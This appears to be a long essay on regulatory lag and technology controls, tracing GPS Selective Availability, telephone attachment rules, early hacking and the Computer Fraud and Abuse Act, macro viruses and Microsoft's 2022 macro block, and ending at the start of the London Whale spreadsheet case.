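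The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was building a larger system for aircraft, the Wide Area Augmentation System. The National Research Council describes a plan in which 24 reference stations would feed two master stations, and satellites would relay the resulting corrections across the country. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) noted in *The Global Positioning System*, a study by the research organisation RAND, that this system would be more accurate than the military's own GPS service. Military planners worried that hostile forces might use it.

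At the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) on the end of Selective Availability, a transportation official said his department was spending $100 million to $120 million that year on systems that corrected GPS signals. Some of this spending would have been necessary even if the Pentagon had not degraded the signal, because aircraft and ships needed fault warnings and some users needed finer accuracy. But the degradation made the FAA's system more complex and expensive. Private companies were already selling corrections accurate to about a metre in most populated parts of the world.

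### The 1995 reviews

The Pentagon did not deny that differential GPS worked. Its representatives told the National Research Council committee that adversaries were more likely to use the plain civilian signal, which took less effort and skill. If an enemy set up a reference station, American forces could find it and jam or destroy it.

The committee replied that any enemy capable of operating GPS-guided weapons could also correct the signals. A reference station was small, cheap and could be installed in under an hour. It could transmit at low power or in very short bursts, which would make it hard to find. Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, also offered undegraded signals. The committee concluded that reliance on Selective Availability was "a strategy that will ultimately fail". It recommended setting the error to zero immediately, keeping the option of restoring it for three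 years, and then removing the feature.

The committee proposed jamming the civilian signal in the area of a conflict instead. Differential GPS still needs the satellite signal it corrects, so jamming would defeat both it and plain GPS, and a jammer that covered GLONASS frequencies could block that system too. American forces would use an encrypted signal on a second frequency. But their receivers normally locked on to the civilian signal first and used it to find the encrypted one, so jamming could disrupt American receivers too. The committee thought that the military could train for these conditions in less than three years and that the technology for better receivers already existed.

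Pace and colleagues were less sure that forces could easily silence every correction service. Corrections might come from a neutral country, or from a network that civilian ships relied on for safety. The medium-frequency signals that coastal beacons use also travel much farther at night, when they reflect off the upper atmosphere. In a simulation of north-east Asia, 13 transmitters covered large areas. Jamming the GPS signal itself avoids the need to silence correction services, but only where the military has a jammer in place.

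The RAND researchers also estimated that satellite guidance would make missiles like the Scud 20 to 25 percent more accurate, with no appreciable military effect, and that degrading the signal made little difference to this gain. Cruise missiles could hit ports and airfields using the degraded signal, and chemical, biological or nuclear warheads did not need to land precisely. Selective Availability helped mainly against attacks on small, hardened targets, which would survive a miss of 100 metres, but an attacker could overcome it with differential GPS.

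This analysis weakens one of the committee's own arguments as well as the Pentagon's. If most attackers gained little from better accuracy, then neither the spread of corrections nor removing the degradation was very dangerous. The Pentagon was still right that the extra step of obtaining corrections might deter some users, though neither study had evidence of how many.

### Turning it off

The U.S. Congress' *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless it submitted a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians. In March 1996, the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) stated the government's intention to end Selective Availability within a decade, with the president reviewing its use every year from 2000. The policy directed the Defense Department to develop ways of preventing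 hostile use of GPS and its correction systems, and the Department of Transportation to build more of those systems.

The Pentagon began a formal review in December 1998. Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defense who ordered it, told reporters that the timing of ending the deliberate error had depended on tests showing that the signal could be denied in a chosen area. The final convincing test came at about the same time as the review's report, in February 2000. On the night of 1 May 2000, controllers set the error to zero on every satellite. Civilian accuracy improved from about 100 metres to between 10 and 20, and users did not need new receivers.

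In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, President Clinton (2000) cited three points in support of the decision, namely the benefits to transport, science and business, threat assessments that predicted minimal harm to national security, and the new ability to deny signals regionally. According to the official question-and-answer sheet, the growth of differential services had also essentially eliminated the advantage Selective Availability once gave.

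White House staff were more candid about the risks and motives in memos published by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026). They wrote that the decision was "not risk-free", but that adversary systems using GPS for targeting had not appeared as expected. In the memo to the president, they also hoped the decision would discourage Europe from building Galileo, a rival satellite system that Europe built anyway. At the press briefing, however, an official said that other countries' systems had not really driven the decision.

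The regulatory lag was nearly ten years, counted from the Coast Guard's first continuous broadcast. It was less than six if Congress's deadline counts as the first binding response, though the Pentagon could satisfy that provision with a plan. Meanwhile, many civilians paid several hundred dollars extra for a receiver that could use corrections, or accepted poor accuracy. The military used the time to develop and test a replacement for the blurring.

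### Limiting the signal in one region

The new strategy controlled access to GPS in the area of fighting rather than from the satellites. Money refused to describe the method or its range, but said that if the military denied GPS in the Balkans, users in Berlin or Athens would have no problem. Civilians inside the area would be much worse off than under the old system, because they would have no usable signal.

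Jamming does not stop a missile that can navigate without satellites for the last part of its flight. An inertial navigation system does this by tracking the missile's own movements, but its errors grow with time. Pace and colleagues calculated that the error of a system close to the best a developing country could legally buy would exceed that of degraded GPS after about two minutes. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in that time. Jamming that began more than 30 kilometres from the target would make this missile less accurate than Selective Availability had. A missile with better instruments could tolerate a longer interruption.

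The shutdown was also easy to reverse, as Collingridge had advised for decisions under uncertainty. Clinton kept the encrypted military signal in operation and told the Pentagon to do nothing that would prevent it from restoring Selective Availability. The White House did not announce until 2007 that the government would stop buying satellites with the feature (*Statement by the Press Secretary*, 2007).

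Together, these precautions justify the shutdown better than the failure of the old control does. A control that skilled adversaries can evade may still stop careless ones, and the absence of GPS-guided attacks before 2000 could mean either that Selective Availability had deterred them or that few adversaries had suitable weapons. The government did not have to determine which explanation was right, because it had a substitute that also worked against corrected signals. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the substitute worked, because the tests were secret and the threat assessments predate consumer drones with satellite navigation.

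Differential GPS remained in use after the restriction that had helped create demand for it ended. Surveyors still needed accuracy to within a metre, and ships still needed warnings about faulty satellites. The Coast Guard eventually ended its differential GPS broadcasts. By then, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Discontinues Differential GPS Broadcast*, ordinary GPS had become accurate enough for ships, and the FAA's system was also available.

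## Connecting personal computers to telephone lines and networks

The US government restricted computer exports and GPS to withhold an ability, and people got around the restrictions with add-ons. Regulators of the telephone network instead forced a near-monopoly to accept add-ons, and tested each device for harm to the network. The tests did not cover what a computer might do to other computers it connected to. By 1983, teenagers in Milwaukee had used home computers to break into a computer at a nuclear weapons laboratory.

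### The right to attach a device

For much of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its affiliates ran most of the US telephone network and supplied the telephones. Their tariff, the published terms of service, prohibited customers from attaching anything the company had not supplied. The company could remove any such device or cut off the customer's line.

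Thomas Carter of Dallas sold a device that broke this rule. His Carterfone linked a telephone to a two-way radio. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, and a circuit switched on the radio transmitter whenever the telephone caller spoke. Carter's company sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966. The telephone companies told customers they could not use the device, so Carter sued, and the court referred the dispute over the tariff to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service.

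Nicholas Johnson's opinion for the commission, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), held that the tariff was unlawful because it barred harmless devices along with harmful ones. AT&T had argued that a company responsible for the whole system must control every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. Johnson found no adequate evidence for the first claim. He answered the second by saying that telephone companies could revise their technical standards as the network improved, and that owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them. He relied on a 1956 court decision about the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece. That decision protected uses of the telephone that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

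The ruling let telephone companies exclude harmful devices but did not settle how to identify them. AT&T's new tariffs still barred customers from using their own equipment for network control signalling, such as dialling. Objectors told the FCC that this ban, too, applied whether or not the equipment did any harm. According to the online History of Computer Communications, an April 1973 study of 1,523 problems with customers' equipment concluded that the equipment had made telephone service worse, but five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

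### What registration tested

The FCC then created a registration scheme, Part 68 of its rules. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) described the scheme as a compromise. Telephone companies had to accept equipment from any manufacturer if it met technical conditions for protecting the network. Manufacturers did not have to register their products, but customers had no right to connect unregistered telephones, so few would buy them.

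The conditions guarded against electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, faults in their billing equipment, and worse service for other customers. The tests listed in a 1997 FCC order include limits on voltage, leakage current and signal power. A signal that is too strong, for example, can spill into neighbouring lines and disturb other people's calls.

Part 68 regulated a device's quality or performance only where these affected the network. Its definition of harm even excluded worse service for the person at the other end of the call, and *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network*, in the current Code of Federal Regulations, keeps that exclusion. Part 68 therefore did not protect a computer that answered a stranger's call. Better electrical tests would not have helped, since tones carrying a stolen password are no more dangerous to a telephone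 line than tones carrying any other data.

The scheme seems to have worked well for its own purpose. The FCC credited it with lower prices and many new products, including computer modems, though the commission was judging its own rules. By 2000 it was confident enough in the industry to propose handing over most of the scheme, according to the FCC's *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001). An industry council now publishes the technical conditions.

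### What a modem added

A modem turns a computer's data into tones that a telephone line can carry, and a second modem at the other end turns them back into data. Common models of the early 1980s sent about 300 bits per second. Each character took about ten bits, so a modem sent about 30 characters per second and took about a minute to fill a screen of 24 lines of 80 characters.

The modem connection was too slow for large files but fast enough for typing commands. The distant computer did the calculating, so even a cheap home machine could operate a large one. A modem let the owner of a home computer reach thousands of other machines without making the computer itself more powerful, whereas clustering had made computers faster and corrections had made GPS receivers more accurate.

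The House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials' *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), a report on hearings in autumn 1983, includes an estimate that Americans had about 600,000 computers at home. Between 120,000 and 180,000 of these, or 20 to 30 percent, had modems.

### The 414s

In *I hacked into a nuclear facility in the '80s. You're welcome*, Timothy Winslow (2015) describes how he and his friends got started. They shared an interest in computers, and some of them belonged to an Explorer Scout group that IBM sponsored. In 1982 Winslow bought a modem and a Heathkit computer, which they assembled in a friend's basement. They exchanged tips about interesting systems on electronic bulletin boards, which callers dialled into to leave messages for one another. Some Milwaukee street gangs named themselves after numbered streets, so the friends jokingly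 named themselves after the city's telephone area code, 414.

Breaking in required little skill. The group reached many computers through Telenet, a commercial data network, and some still had the manufacturer's default accounts and passwords. According to the magazine Creative Computing (1984), common defaults such as "system" and "test" worked when members tried Telenet computers at random. Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member, told the House subcommittee that such passwords appeared in the manufacturers' manuals. He said break-ins would have been virtually impossible if owners had changed them, because a computer might need more than ten years to find a long, unknown password.

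On the evening of 9 May 1983, an employee of Los Alamos National Laboratory was working from home when he began to receive messages from a user called "DEMO". According to David Kalat's legal technology column, *Nervous System*, the user did not seem to know which system he was on and kept asking what games it had. The laboratory had left a password from the manufacturer's manual unchanged. The intruders created their own account on the machine, which was unclassified, so that they could return.

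The break-in at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York was more alarming. Time's *The 414 Gang Strikes Again* reported that one Friday in June the hospital's systems manager, Chen Chui, found that a computer that monitored the radiation treatment of 250 patients had failed overnight. A file of billing records worth about $1,500 was missing, and someone had issued passwords to five unauthorised accounts. Chui deleted the accounts, but after the weekend he found a new program that captured legitimate users' passwords and sent them to the intruder. He left a message on the system asking the intruder to call, and about an hour later someone telephoned to apologise. The hospital's computer received about 20 more calls over the next two months.

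Winslow says that the group only looked around and played games, and Kalat attributes the missing records to a clumsy attempt to delete the log of the intruders' activity. But a program that collects passwords seems to go further than looking around. Creative Computing also reported an allegation that a member had seriously damaged files at the Milwaukee School of Engineering about a year earlier. Some members were probably less careful than others, and a careless one could have done serious harm on a machine that helped manage radiation treatment.

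The investigators had to learn the technology as they went. The FBI agent on the case told the Associated Press (2015) that he had not known what a modem was. Time reported that the authorities were investigating seven members, aged 15 to 22, for entering dozens of systems, whereas Winslow puts the number at about a dozen. No federal law prohibited hacking, so prosecutors charged three members, including Winslow, under a law against harassing telephone calls. Winslow received a $500 fine and two years' probation, during which he could not own a modem. Patrick's lawyer negotiated immunity for him.

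### The hearings and the film

Popular accounts often trace American computer crime law to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager with a modem nearly starts a nuclear war. The film did affect the debate. The House subcommittee watched a clip at the September hearing where Patrick was the first witness, and its report uses scenes from the film to explain hacking and stolen passwords. The 414s had also named their extra account at Los Alamos "Joshua", after the password in the film.

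The dates, however, rule out the simplest version of the legend. *WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, more than three weeks after the conversation at Los Alamos. Congress had also begun work on a computer crime law before either event. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on such a bill on 23 September 1982, eight months before the film, and its *Computer crime* (1984) records another by the same subcommittee in November 1983. The film and the 414s probably made an existing proposal more urgent.

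Witnesses at the 1983 hearings were less worried about teenagers than the publicity suggested. The House subcommittee concluded that the greatest threat came from people who already had permission to use a computer. The computer scientist Willis Ware testified that insiders had committed most of the crimes in a collection of about 1,100 cases compiled by Donn Parker of the research institute SRI International. Several witnesses recommended simple technical measures. Ware pointed out that most systems allowed unlimited guesses at a password, and proposed that they disconnect a caller after three or five failures.

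The subcommittee recommended a national commission, more research, better training and voluntary certification of security products. Another House hearing, summarised in an NCJRS abstract (1983), considered a bill requiring the Small Business Administration to have computer security guidelines drawn up for small firms. These proposals would have applied to computers and their owners, while the criminal law that Congress passed applied to intruders.

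### A law against unauthorised access

Members of Congress proposed six bills after the hearings, by Kalat's count. None became law, but Congress included some of their ideas in the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984. The act's computer provisions mainly protected classified information, financial records and government computers. Congress expanded these provisions in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

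Both laws were triggered mainly by access without permission, regardless of the equipment the intruder used. The 1986 act applied to computers used by the government or a bank, and to any computer involved in an offence that spanned computers in different states. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) describes one of the act's offences, in which an intruder damaged information or prevented authorised use, and this caused losses of at least $1,000 within a year or could impair someone's medical care. The Sloan Kettering break-in would probably have qualified, because the callers were in Wisconsin and the hospital was in New York, the missing records were worth $1,500, and the computer monitored patients' treatment.

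The regulatory lag was about 17 months, from the Los Alamos incident in May 1983 to the crime act of October 1984. Counting from the alleged damage at the Milwaukee School of Engineering would add about a year, and earlier intrusions may have left no record. Congress still acted far sooner than the Commerce Department did on clusters. It already had a draft bill, and a law against unauthorised access did not require measuring computers that improved every year.

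### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 machines. It was a worm, meaning that it spread without help from users, although GAO and most newspapers called it a virus. It infected two kinds of larger computer used by universities and laboratories, the VAX and the Sun-3. It did not infect personal computers, which were not yet directly connected to the internet as hosts.

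The worm had four ways of spreading:

- It used a debugging feature in a common mail program, which some suppliers had left switched on by mistake, to send commands to a distant machine.
- It sent a program called fingerd more characters than the program had room for. The excess overwrote part of fingerd with the worm's own instructions.
- It guessed passwords by trying users' names, the same names backwards and a list of 432 words, such as "beethoven" and "wizard".
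- It exploited a convenience on local networks that let users move between trusted computers without entering a password.

The first reports came in at 9 p.m., and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of computers. The usual figure of 6,000 comes from the press and assumes that the worm infected 10 percent of computers on the internet, the estimated share at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Harvard researcher who questioned users online put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files. The cost came mostly from staff time and from computers that became very slow because they were running many copies of the program.

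The network's operators could not have stopped the worm in transit because it looked like legitimate traffic. Part 68 had left the same gap on telephone lines, where a connection could meet every electrical requirement and still carry an intruder's commands.

University experts did most of the repair work. By late on 3 November a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had published fixes for the faults in both programs, and most sites had removed the worm by the following evening. But no organisation was responsible for security across the internet. People who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and many sites protected themselves by disconnecting, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected and several manufacturers had reportedly not supplied fixes.

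In mid-November the Pentagon's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team had a coordinating staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call, but it could only recommend action. GAO wanted the president's science adviser to coordinate a group of federal agencies that would set security policy for the whole internet.

Two intrusions soon afterwards showed how much security depended on individual owners. In both, intruders used a fault in a file transfer program that Berkeley had fixed in October. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had installed the fix on its Berkeley systems, but the manufacturer of its other systems had not yet supplied one. The Mitre Corporation had fixed many of its computers but missed the one that the intruders entered. Publishing a fix also revealed the fault to intruders, so every owner then had to install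 the fix before intruders could use the fault.

### What the access law achieved

GAO doubted in 1989 that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covered every such program. The act did not define "access", and it was unclear whether a worm that only slowed a computer had prevented its authorised use. Prosecutors still won a conviction against Morris in 1990. An appeals court upheld it, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. According to an essay by Zittrain in Boston Review, Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

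The law therefore gave prosecutors a much better tool than the offence of harassing telephone calls. It did not deter Morris, who released his worm two years after Congress passed it, and nobody can say how many others it deterred, because there is no baseline. According to a White House (1983) review of planned FBI testimony, the bureau had no accurate figures on computer crime because it did not record whether a crime involved a computer.

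The act also did little to make computers harder to enter. In his Boston Review essay, Zittrain argues that three informal controls protected the internet through much of the 1990s. Hackers disapproved of destructive programs, professional administrators ran most of the connected machines, and nobody had found a way to make money from malicious code. All three weakened as households connected their computers and criminals learned to profit from malicious code, for example by renting out botnets (large groups of infected computers under one person's control). A study in December 2005 found that 81 percent of home computers lacked basic protection such as up-to-date antivirus software. By then, viruses had been spreading through e-mail attachments for years, some of them as document macros.

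Zittrain thinks a ban on writing or distributing harmful code would not solve this problem, because skilled offenders are hard to identify and often live in countries that will not cooperate. It might also discourage amateurs from sharing useful programs. A law against unauthorised access has the same enforcement problem, because it works only if the police can find and prosecute the intruder.

Congress later extended the act to almost any computer connected to the internet, and courts disagreed about its scope. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a Georgia police sergeant had not exceeded his authorised access when he searched a licence plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. The court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files or databases that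 are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain. The majority worried that a broader reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer against office rules.

After the decision, the act still covered outsiders such as the 414s, who had no right to enter the systems at all. But it no longer covered many of the insiders whom the House subcommittee had considered the greatest threat in 1984. Employers and prosecutors can still use other laws against those insiders.

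### Zittrain's warning

Zittrain values the openness of the personal computer for its generativity, but argued in 2006 that the same openness could destroy it. Any system that lets people run programs written by strangers also lets them run malicious ones. He expected repeated attacks to lead consumers to value stability over openness, and manufacturers and governments to respond by locking devices down. A long series of ruined files and stolen passwords would be enough to cause this change, even without a catastrophe.

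In Boston Review he described two ways this could happen. People might replace their computers with "tethered" appliances, such as games consoles and the first iPhone, which the manufacturer could alter remotely but outsiders could not. Or they might keep their computers but let someone else decide which programs could run on them. He thought the loss would affect more than hobbyists, because open computers also restrain the makers of closed products. If a digital video recorder has too many restrictions, for instance, people can record television on a computer instead. But few people buy a computer for that reason, so this protection could disappear without anyone choosing to give it up.

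Zittrain's forecast was partly right. Apple opened the iPhone to outside developers in 2008, as Grimmelmann and Ohm noted in their criticism of his theory. But it has kept the power to approve or reject each program, much as AT&T once decided what customers could attach to its lines. Personal computers still run software from almost anyone, and many people now own both kinds of device, so the outcome is less bleak than Zittrain feared.

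Zittrain wanted to make openness safer without giving a single company this power. He proposed dividing a computer into two virtual machines, a "green" one for important documents and reliable programs and a "red" one for experiments, which the owner could reset after an infection. He conceded that people would eventually want to move files from red to green, and that someone would still have to decide which programs were safe enough for green. He also suggested software that would show how many other people were running an unfamiliar program and whether experts among them vouched for it.

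Google had already put a related idea into use in 2006, when it began to mark search results that led to websites containing hidden malicious code. It did this with StopBadware, a project that Zittrain's own research centre helped to run. Many of the sites belonged to legitimate businesses that did not know hackers had altered them. Earlier warnings to site owners had produced little response, but when Google's label appeared, visitors stayed away and owners rushed to repair their sites. StopBadware received more review requests than it could easily handle, and a site kept its warning until someone had checked it. Zittrain admitted that this was rough justice for businesses labelled by mistake.

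## Adding macros to spreadsheets and documents

A macro is a series of commands that a user stores in an application, such as a spreadsheet program, to run again later. Macros let office workers automate tedious jobs without waiting for a new version of the software, but they also meant that opening a document could start a program written by a stranger. The first macro virus to spread among the public appeared in 1995. Microsoft, which made the affected software, did not begin blocking macros from the internet by default until 2022. Meanwhile, spreadsheets had become so powerful that banks ran important calculations in files their own staff had built.

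### From calculating sheet to programmable application

In the spreadsheet program VisiCalc, users typed numbers into some cells of a grid and formulas into others. When a number changed, the program updated every result that depended on it. But a formula only returns a value to the sheet, so it cannot open another file, print a page or repeat a job for each of thirty shops.

Lotus 1-2-3, released in 1983, offered macros. The simplest kind is a recording, in which the application stores the keys a user presses and replays them later. *Throwback Thursday* (Muttik, 1999) explains that users can also write macros in special languages, usually based on real programming languages such as BASIC. By the late 1990s, the most advanced of these were as complex as general-purpose languages. Microsoft added a macro language, Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), to Excel in 1993. Accountants who had never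 thought of themselves as programmers could now write software inside a program they already used every day.

Suppose each of a chain's thirty shops sends the head office a workbook of its weekly sales. Every Monday a clerk opens each workbook, copies the total into a summary and marks the shop in red if its sales have fallen by more than a tenth. At four minutes a shop, this takes two hours. A macro can do it in under a minute and does not skip a shop by accident.

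In this case the spreadsheet program is the base technology and the macro is the add-on. To help a clerk, the macro must be able to open, read and change other files, preferably without asking permission each time, and a virus needs the same abilities.

### Documents that ran as programs

Lotus 1-2-3 had never had a virus problem, although researchers had shown that a Lotus macro could copy itself from one file to another. Muttik attributes the lack of a problem to the simplicity of the macro language, which could reach files only through the program's menus, so a user would have seen the infection happen on screen. The macro languages in Microsoft's programs were far more capable. In December 1994 the researcher Joel McNamara wrote two macro viruses, one for Word and one for Excel, to demonstrate the danger.

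A virus called Concept appeared among ordinary users in the summer of 1995. It was written in WordBasic, then Word's programming language, and did little besides copy itself and display a small box containing the number 1. According to Trend Micro's *20 Years of Macro Malware*, some of the CDs Microsoft released for Windows 95 carried it. Muttik says it soon became the most widespread virus ever.

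The Concept virus got past people's defences because they were guarding against a different kind of file. Martin (2016) recalls in *Throwback Thursday* that in 1995 DOS viruses outnumbered all others by more than 100 to 1, and few people had taken any interest in the internal format of Word and Excel files. Users had learned to distrust programs from strangers, but a letter or a budget looked like data. AI systems that read documents containing hidden instructions face a version of the same problem. Because Concept's macro ran inside Word, it could also spread between PCs, Macintoshes and DEC Alphas, which had previously needed separate viruses.

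Macro viruses reached Excel with Laroux, which the online history *Laroux* dates to July 1996 and Trend Micro to 1995. It copied itself into a workbook that Excel opened automatically at every start, so one infected file could affect all of a user's later work. By September 1999, Muttik had counted about 5,000 macro viruses, an average of more than three new ones a day since Concept.

Antivirus companies had trouble finding every macro virus. Muttik describes the Office format of the time as a file system within a file, which could hold text, pictures and other documents. A presentation might contain a spreadsheet containing a letter with an infected macro, and a scanner had to unpack every layer. Scanning also produced false alarms. Deleted data often stayed in unused parts of a file, so a user might find the virus name "laroux" in a workbook with no macros and panic.

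Concept spread only as fast as people exchanged documents. Melissa, a Word virus released in March 1999, used a connection between Word and Microsoft's e-mail program, Outlook, to send an infected document to the first 50 addresses it found. The messages came from someone the recipient knew. If one recipient in ten opened the document on a computer with both programs, each infection would cause five more. At that rate, the seventh round alone would produce 78,125 new infections, and a round could take less than an hour in a busy office.

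Prosecutors charged Melissa's author, David L. Smith, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he pleaded guilty. The act did not require Microsoft to change Word or Outlook.

### Warnings and the "enable" button

Microsoft first responded with a warning in Office 97. When a user opened a file that seemed to contain macros, a box appeared with the choice of whether to let them run. The check was crude, and Muttik points out that it could still flag a file after its macros had been removed, because an empty storage area could remain. Many legitimate files also contained macros, so users saw the warning often and usually came to no harm by dismissing it.

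Macro viruses became rare for a time. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) attributes this largely to security improvements Microsoft made to Office in the early 2000s. Those improvements may not fully explain the decline, because attackers also had other options in those years, such as sending programs as ordinary attachments.

Macro attacks returned in the 2010s, and this time the attackers relied on persuasion. In a typical malicious document, they gave the reader a reason to enable macros, such as seeing the document's contents. Sophos' *That didn't last! Microsoft turns off the Office security* describes how they often included an arrow pointing to the right button. Once enabled, the macro downloaded other malware. It no longer needed to copy itself into other documents, because the attackers could send more e-mails.

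Macro malware returned partly because some companies had started blocking program files sent by e-mail, according to a researcher quoted in eWeek's *Visual Basic Rises Again as a Document Malware Scripting Language*. He said this made a document with a macro the perfect way in. The companies blocked files by type, so Office documents got through even when they behaved like programs. The researcher also thought that ready-made templates had helped attackers adopt VBA.

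By then Microsoft had added another barrier, Protected View, which was introduced with Office 2010 and opened files from the internet in a restricted, read-only mode. A reader could look at a document safely but had to leave Protected View to edit it or run its macros. But a reader who believed the document's instructions would click once to leave Protected View and again to enable the macros.

Even a good warning does little for an organisation when the attacker can try many people. If 200 employees receive a malicious document and each has a 2% chance of enabling its macros, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

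1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup> ≈ 98%

Training that halved each employee's chance of a mistake from 2% to 1% would still leave the organisation with an 87% chance of at least one. The percentages for individual employees are invented, but the arithmetic shows why security staff put little faith in warnings. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, said experience had shown users would click on any warning.

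Organisations could get stronger protection from 2016, when Microsoft gave Office 2016 a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet. Administrators could apply it across a company so that employees had no button to enable the macros, but it was off by default. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* says that turning it on was easy in theory but awkward in practice for small businesses and home users, who were also the least likely to have heard of it.

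### Blocked unless the user objects

On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would turn the block on for everyone. In a statement quoted by Thurrott, Kellie Eickmeyer of Microsoft conceded that the old notification bar was weak. It let users enable macros by clicking a button, often without knowing what they were agreeing to. The new rule covered VBA macros in five Office applications. According to Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022), Microsoft had disabled Excel 4.0 macros, an older kind, the month before.

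The block relies on a label called the Mark of the Web, which Windows attaches to files from the internet. Office does not run macros in documents that carry the label. Check Point Research's *The Death of "Please Enable Macros" and What it Means* (2022) observes that Office had technically blocked macros by default before, but users could enable them by clicking a button. The new button instead led to an article about the risks. The article also explained how to remove the label, so users could still run the macros, but this took several deliberate steps outside the document.

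The block reached some users in April. Microsoft withdrew it in early July, citing feedback, and announced on 20 July that it would return. For a few weeks, the main protection against a leading form of attack depended on how one company weighed its customers' complaints.

Macros were still a serious threat in early 2022. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites figures from two security companies. Expel found that attackers first got in through macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files in 82% of the incidents it classed as leading up to ransomware, though this figure combines the two methods. Malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads that Netskope blocked.

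### What attackers did next

Two security companies measured a fall in macro attacks. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that the use of VBA and Excel 4.0 macros in campaigns the company tracked dropped by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly gives Proofpoint's VBA counts as just under 70 campaigns in the first month and just over 21 in the last. Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* reports a similar change in Sophos's detections.

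The timing complicates the usual explanation, because Proofpoint's period ended before Microsoft withdrew and reinstated the VBA block in July, and for most of that period the block had not reached anyone. Proofpoint attributes the decline to Microsoft's announcements, which began in October 2021 with one on Excel 4.0 macros. That is plausible, because a criminal group that expects its method to fail has good reason to practise another. But two monthly counts from one company are not enough to separate the effect of the announcements from ordinary changes in which groups were active. The counts are also of campaigns, and one campaign may reach far more people than another.

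Attackers moved much of their activity to other file types. Over the same nine months, according to Proofpoint figures reproduced by Information Security Buzz, the use of ISO files, which are copies of whole disks, rose by more than 150%. The use of Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675%, to almost eighteen times the earlier level, though probably from a small number. Both types could get around the macro block. In June 2022 NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, warned of the same change in its *TTP Advisory* (2022), and said that criminals were also inserting their own replies into stolen e-mail conversations more often. Wixey also saw more attacks using obscure archive formats, which can be harder for security products to inspect.

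None of these companies measured whether fewer people had their computers infected. The block at least forced attackers to abandon a method that had worked for years, though they adapted within months. An unexpected disk image probably also looks stranger to an office worker than an unexpected Word invoice.

### Why the default took 27 years

A warning leaves the decision to the person the attacker is trying to fool, while that person is reading the attacker's explanation. With a default block, someone who does nothing is safe, and only the relatively few people who need a macro from the internet have to make an effort. If the block reduced each employee's chance of running the macro from 2% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one person running it in an organisation of 200 would fall from 98% to 18%.

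A software company can also deliver such a change to a very large number of computers through an ordinary update, without finding the attackers or persuading every small firm to alter a setting. A law against unauthorised access lacks these advantages. Microsoft controlled the base technology and the interface between Office and downloaded files, so it could intervene where neither the police nor users could.

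Microsoft's reasons for waiting are less certain. TechTarget reported that Microsoft declined to comment on the change and that the reason for making it in 2022 was unclear. The most likely explanation is that a block would interrupt legitimate work and prompt complaints to Microsoft, while the victim bore most of the damage from an infection. Businesses had built daily routines on macros, and many exchanged files with suppliers or downloaded them from their own websites. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, and Microsoft's withdrawal of the block in July 2022 suggests that the objections were still strong after a quarter of a century.

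The lull of the 2000s probably reduced the urgency too, and the optional setting let Microsoft offer protection to large customers without upsetting the rest. Technical obstacles explain only part of the delay. Office needed a reliable way to tell which files came from the internet, but Protected View was already doing this in 2010, twelve years before the default changed.

Nothing binding required Microsoft to act in the 27 years between Concept in summer 1995 and July 2022, so the delay was not a regulatory lag in the strict sense. The company could also withdraw the protection without anyone's approval, as it did that July.

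### The London Whale's spreadsheets

Viruses came from outsiders, but the same software also created a risk inside banks, where employees used spreadsheets to build systems that nobody had tested as software. When a bank buys or writes a trading system, specialists normally specify it, test it and record every change. An analyst on a short deadline can bypass those controls by building a spreadsheet in Excel.

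The best-known example comes from JPMorgan Chase. In early 2012 traders in its Chief Investment Office held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of them was Bruno Iksil, whom other traders nicknamed the London Whale. The strategy lost money, and on 23 March the head of the office ordered the traders to stop. By December the losses had reached $6.2 billion.

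The office measured the risk of these positions with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst days. If the one-day VaR at the 95% level is $100 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in twenty. Banks set limits on VaR, so a trader who exceeds the limit has to reduce the positions.

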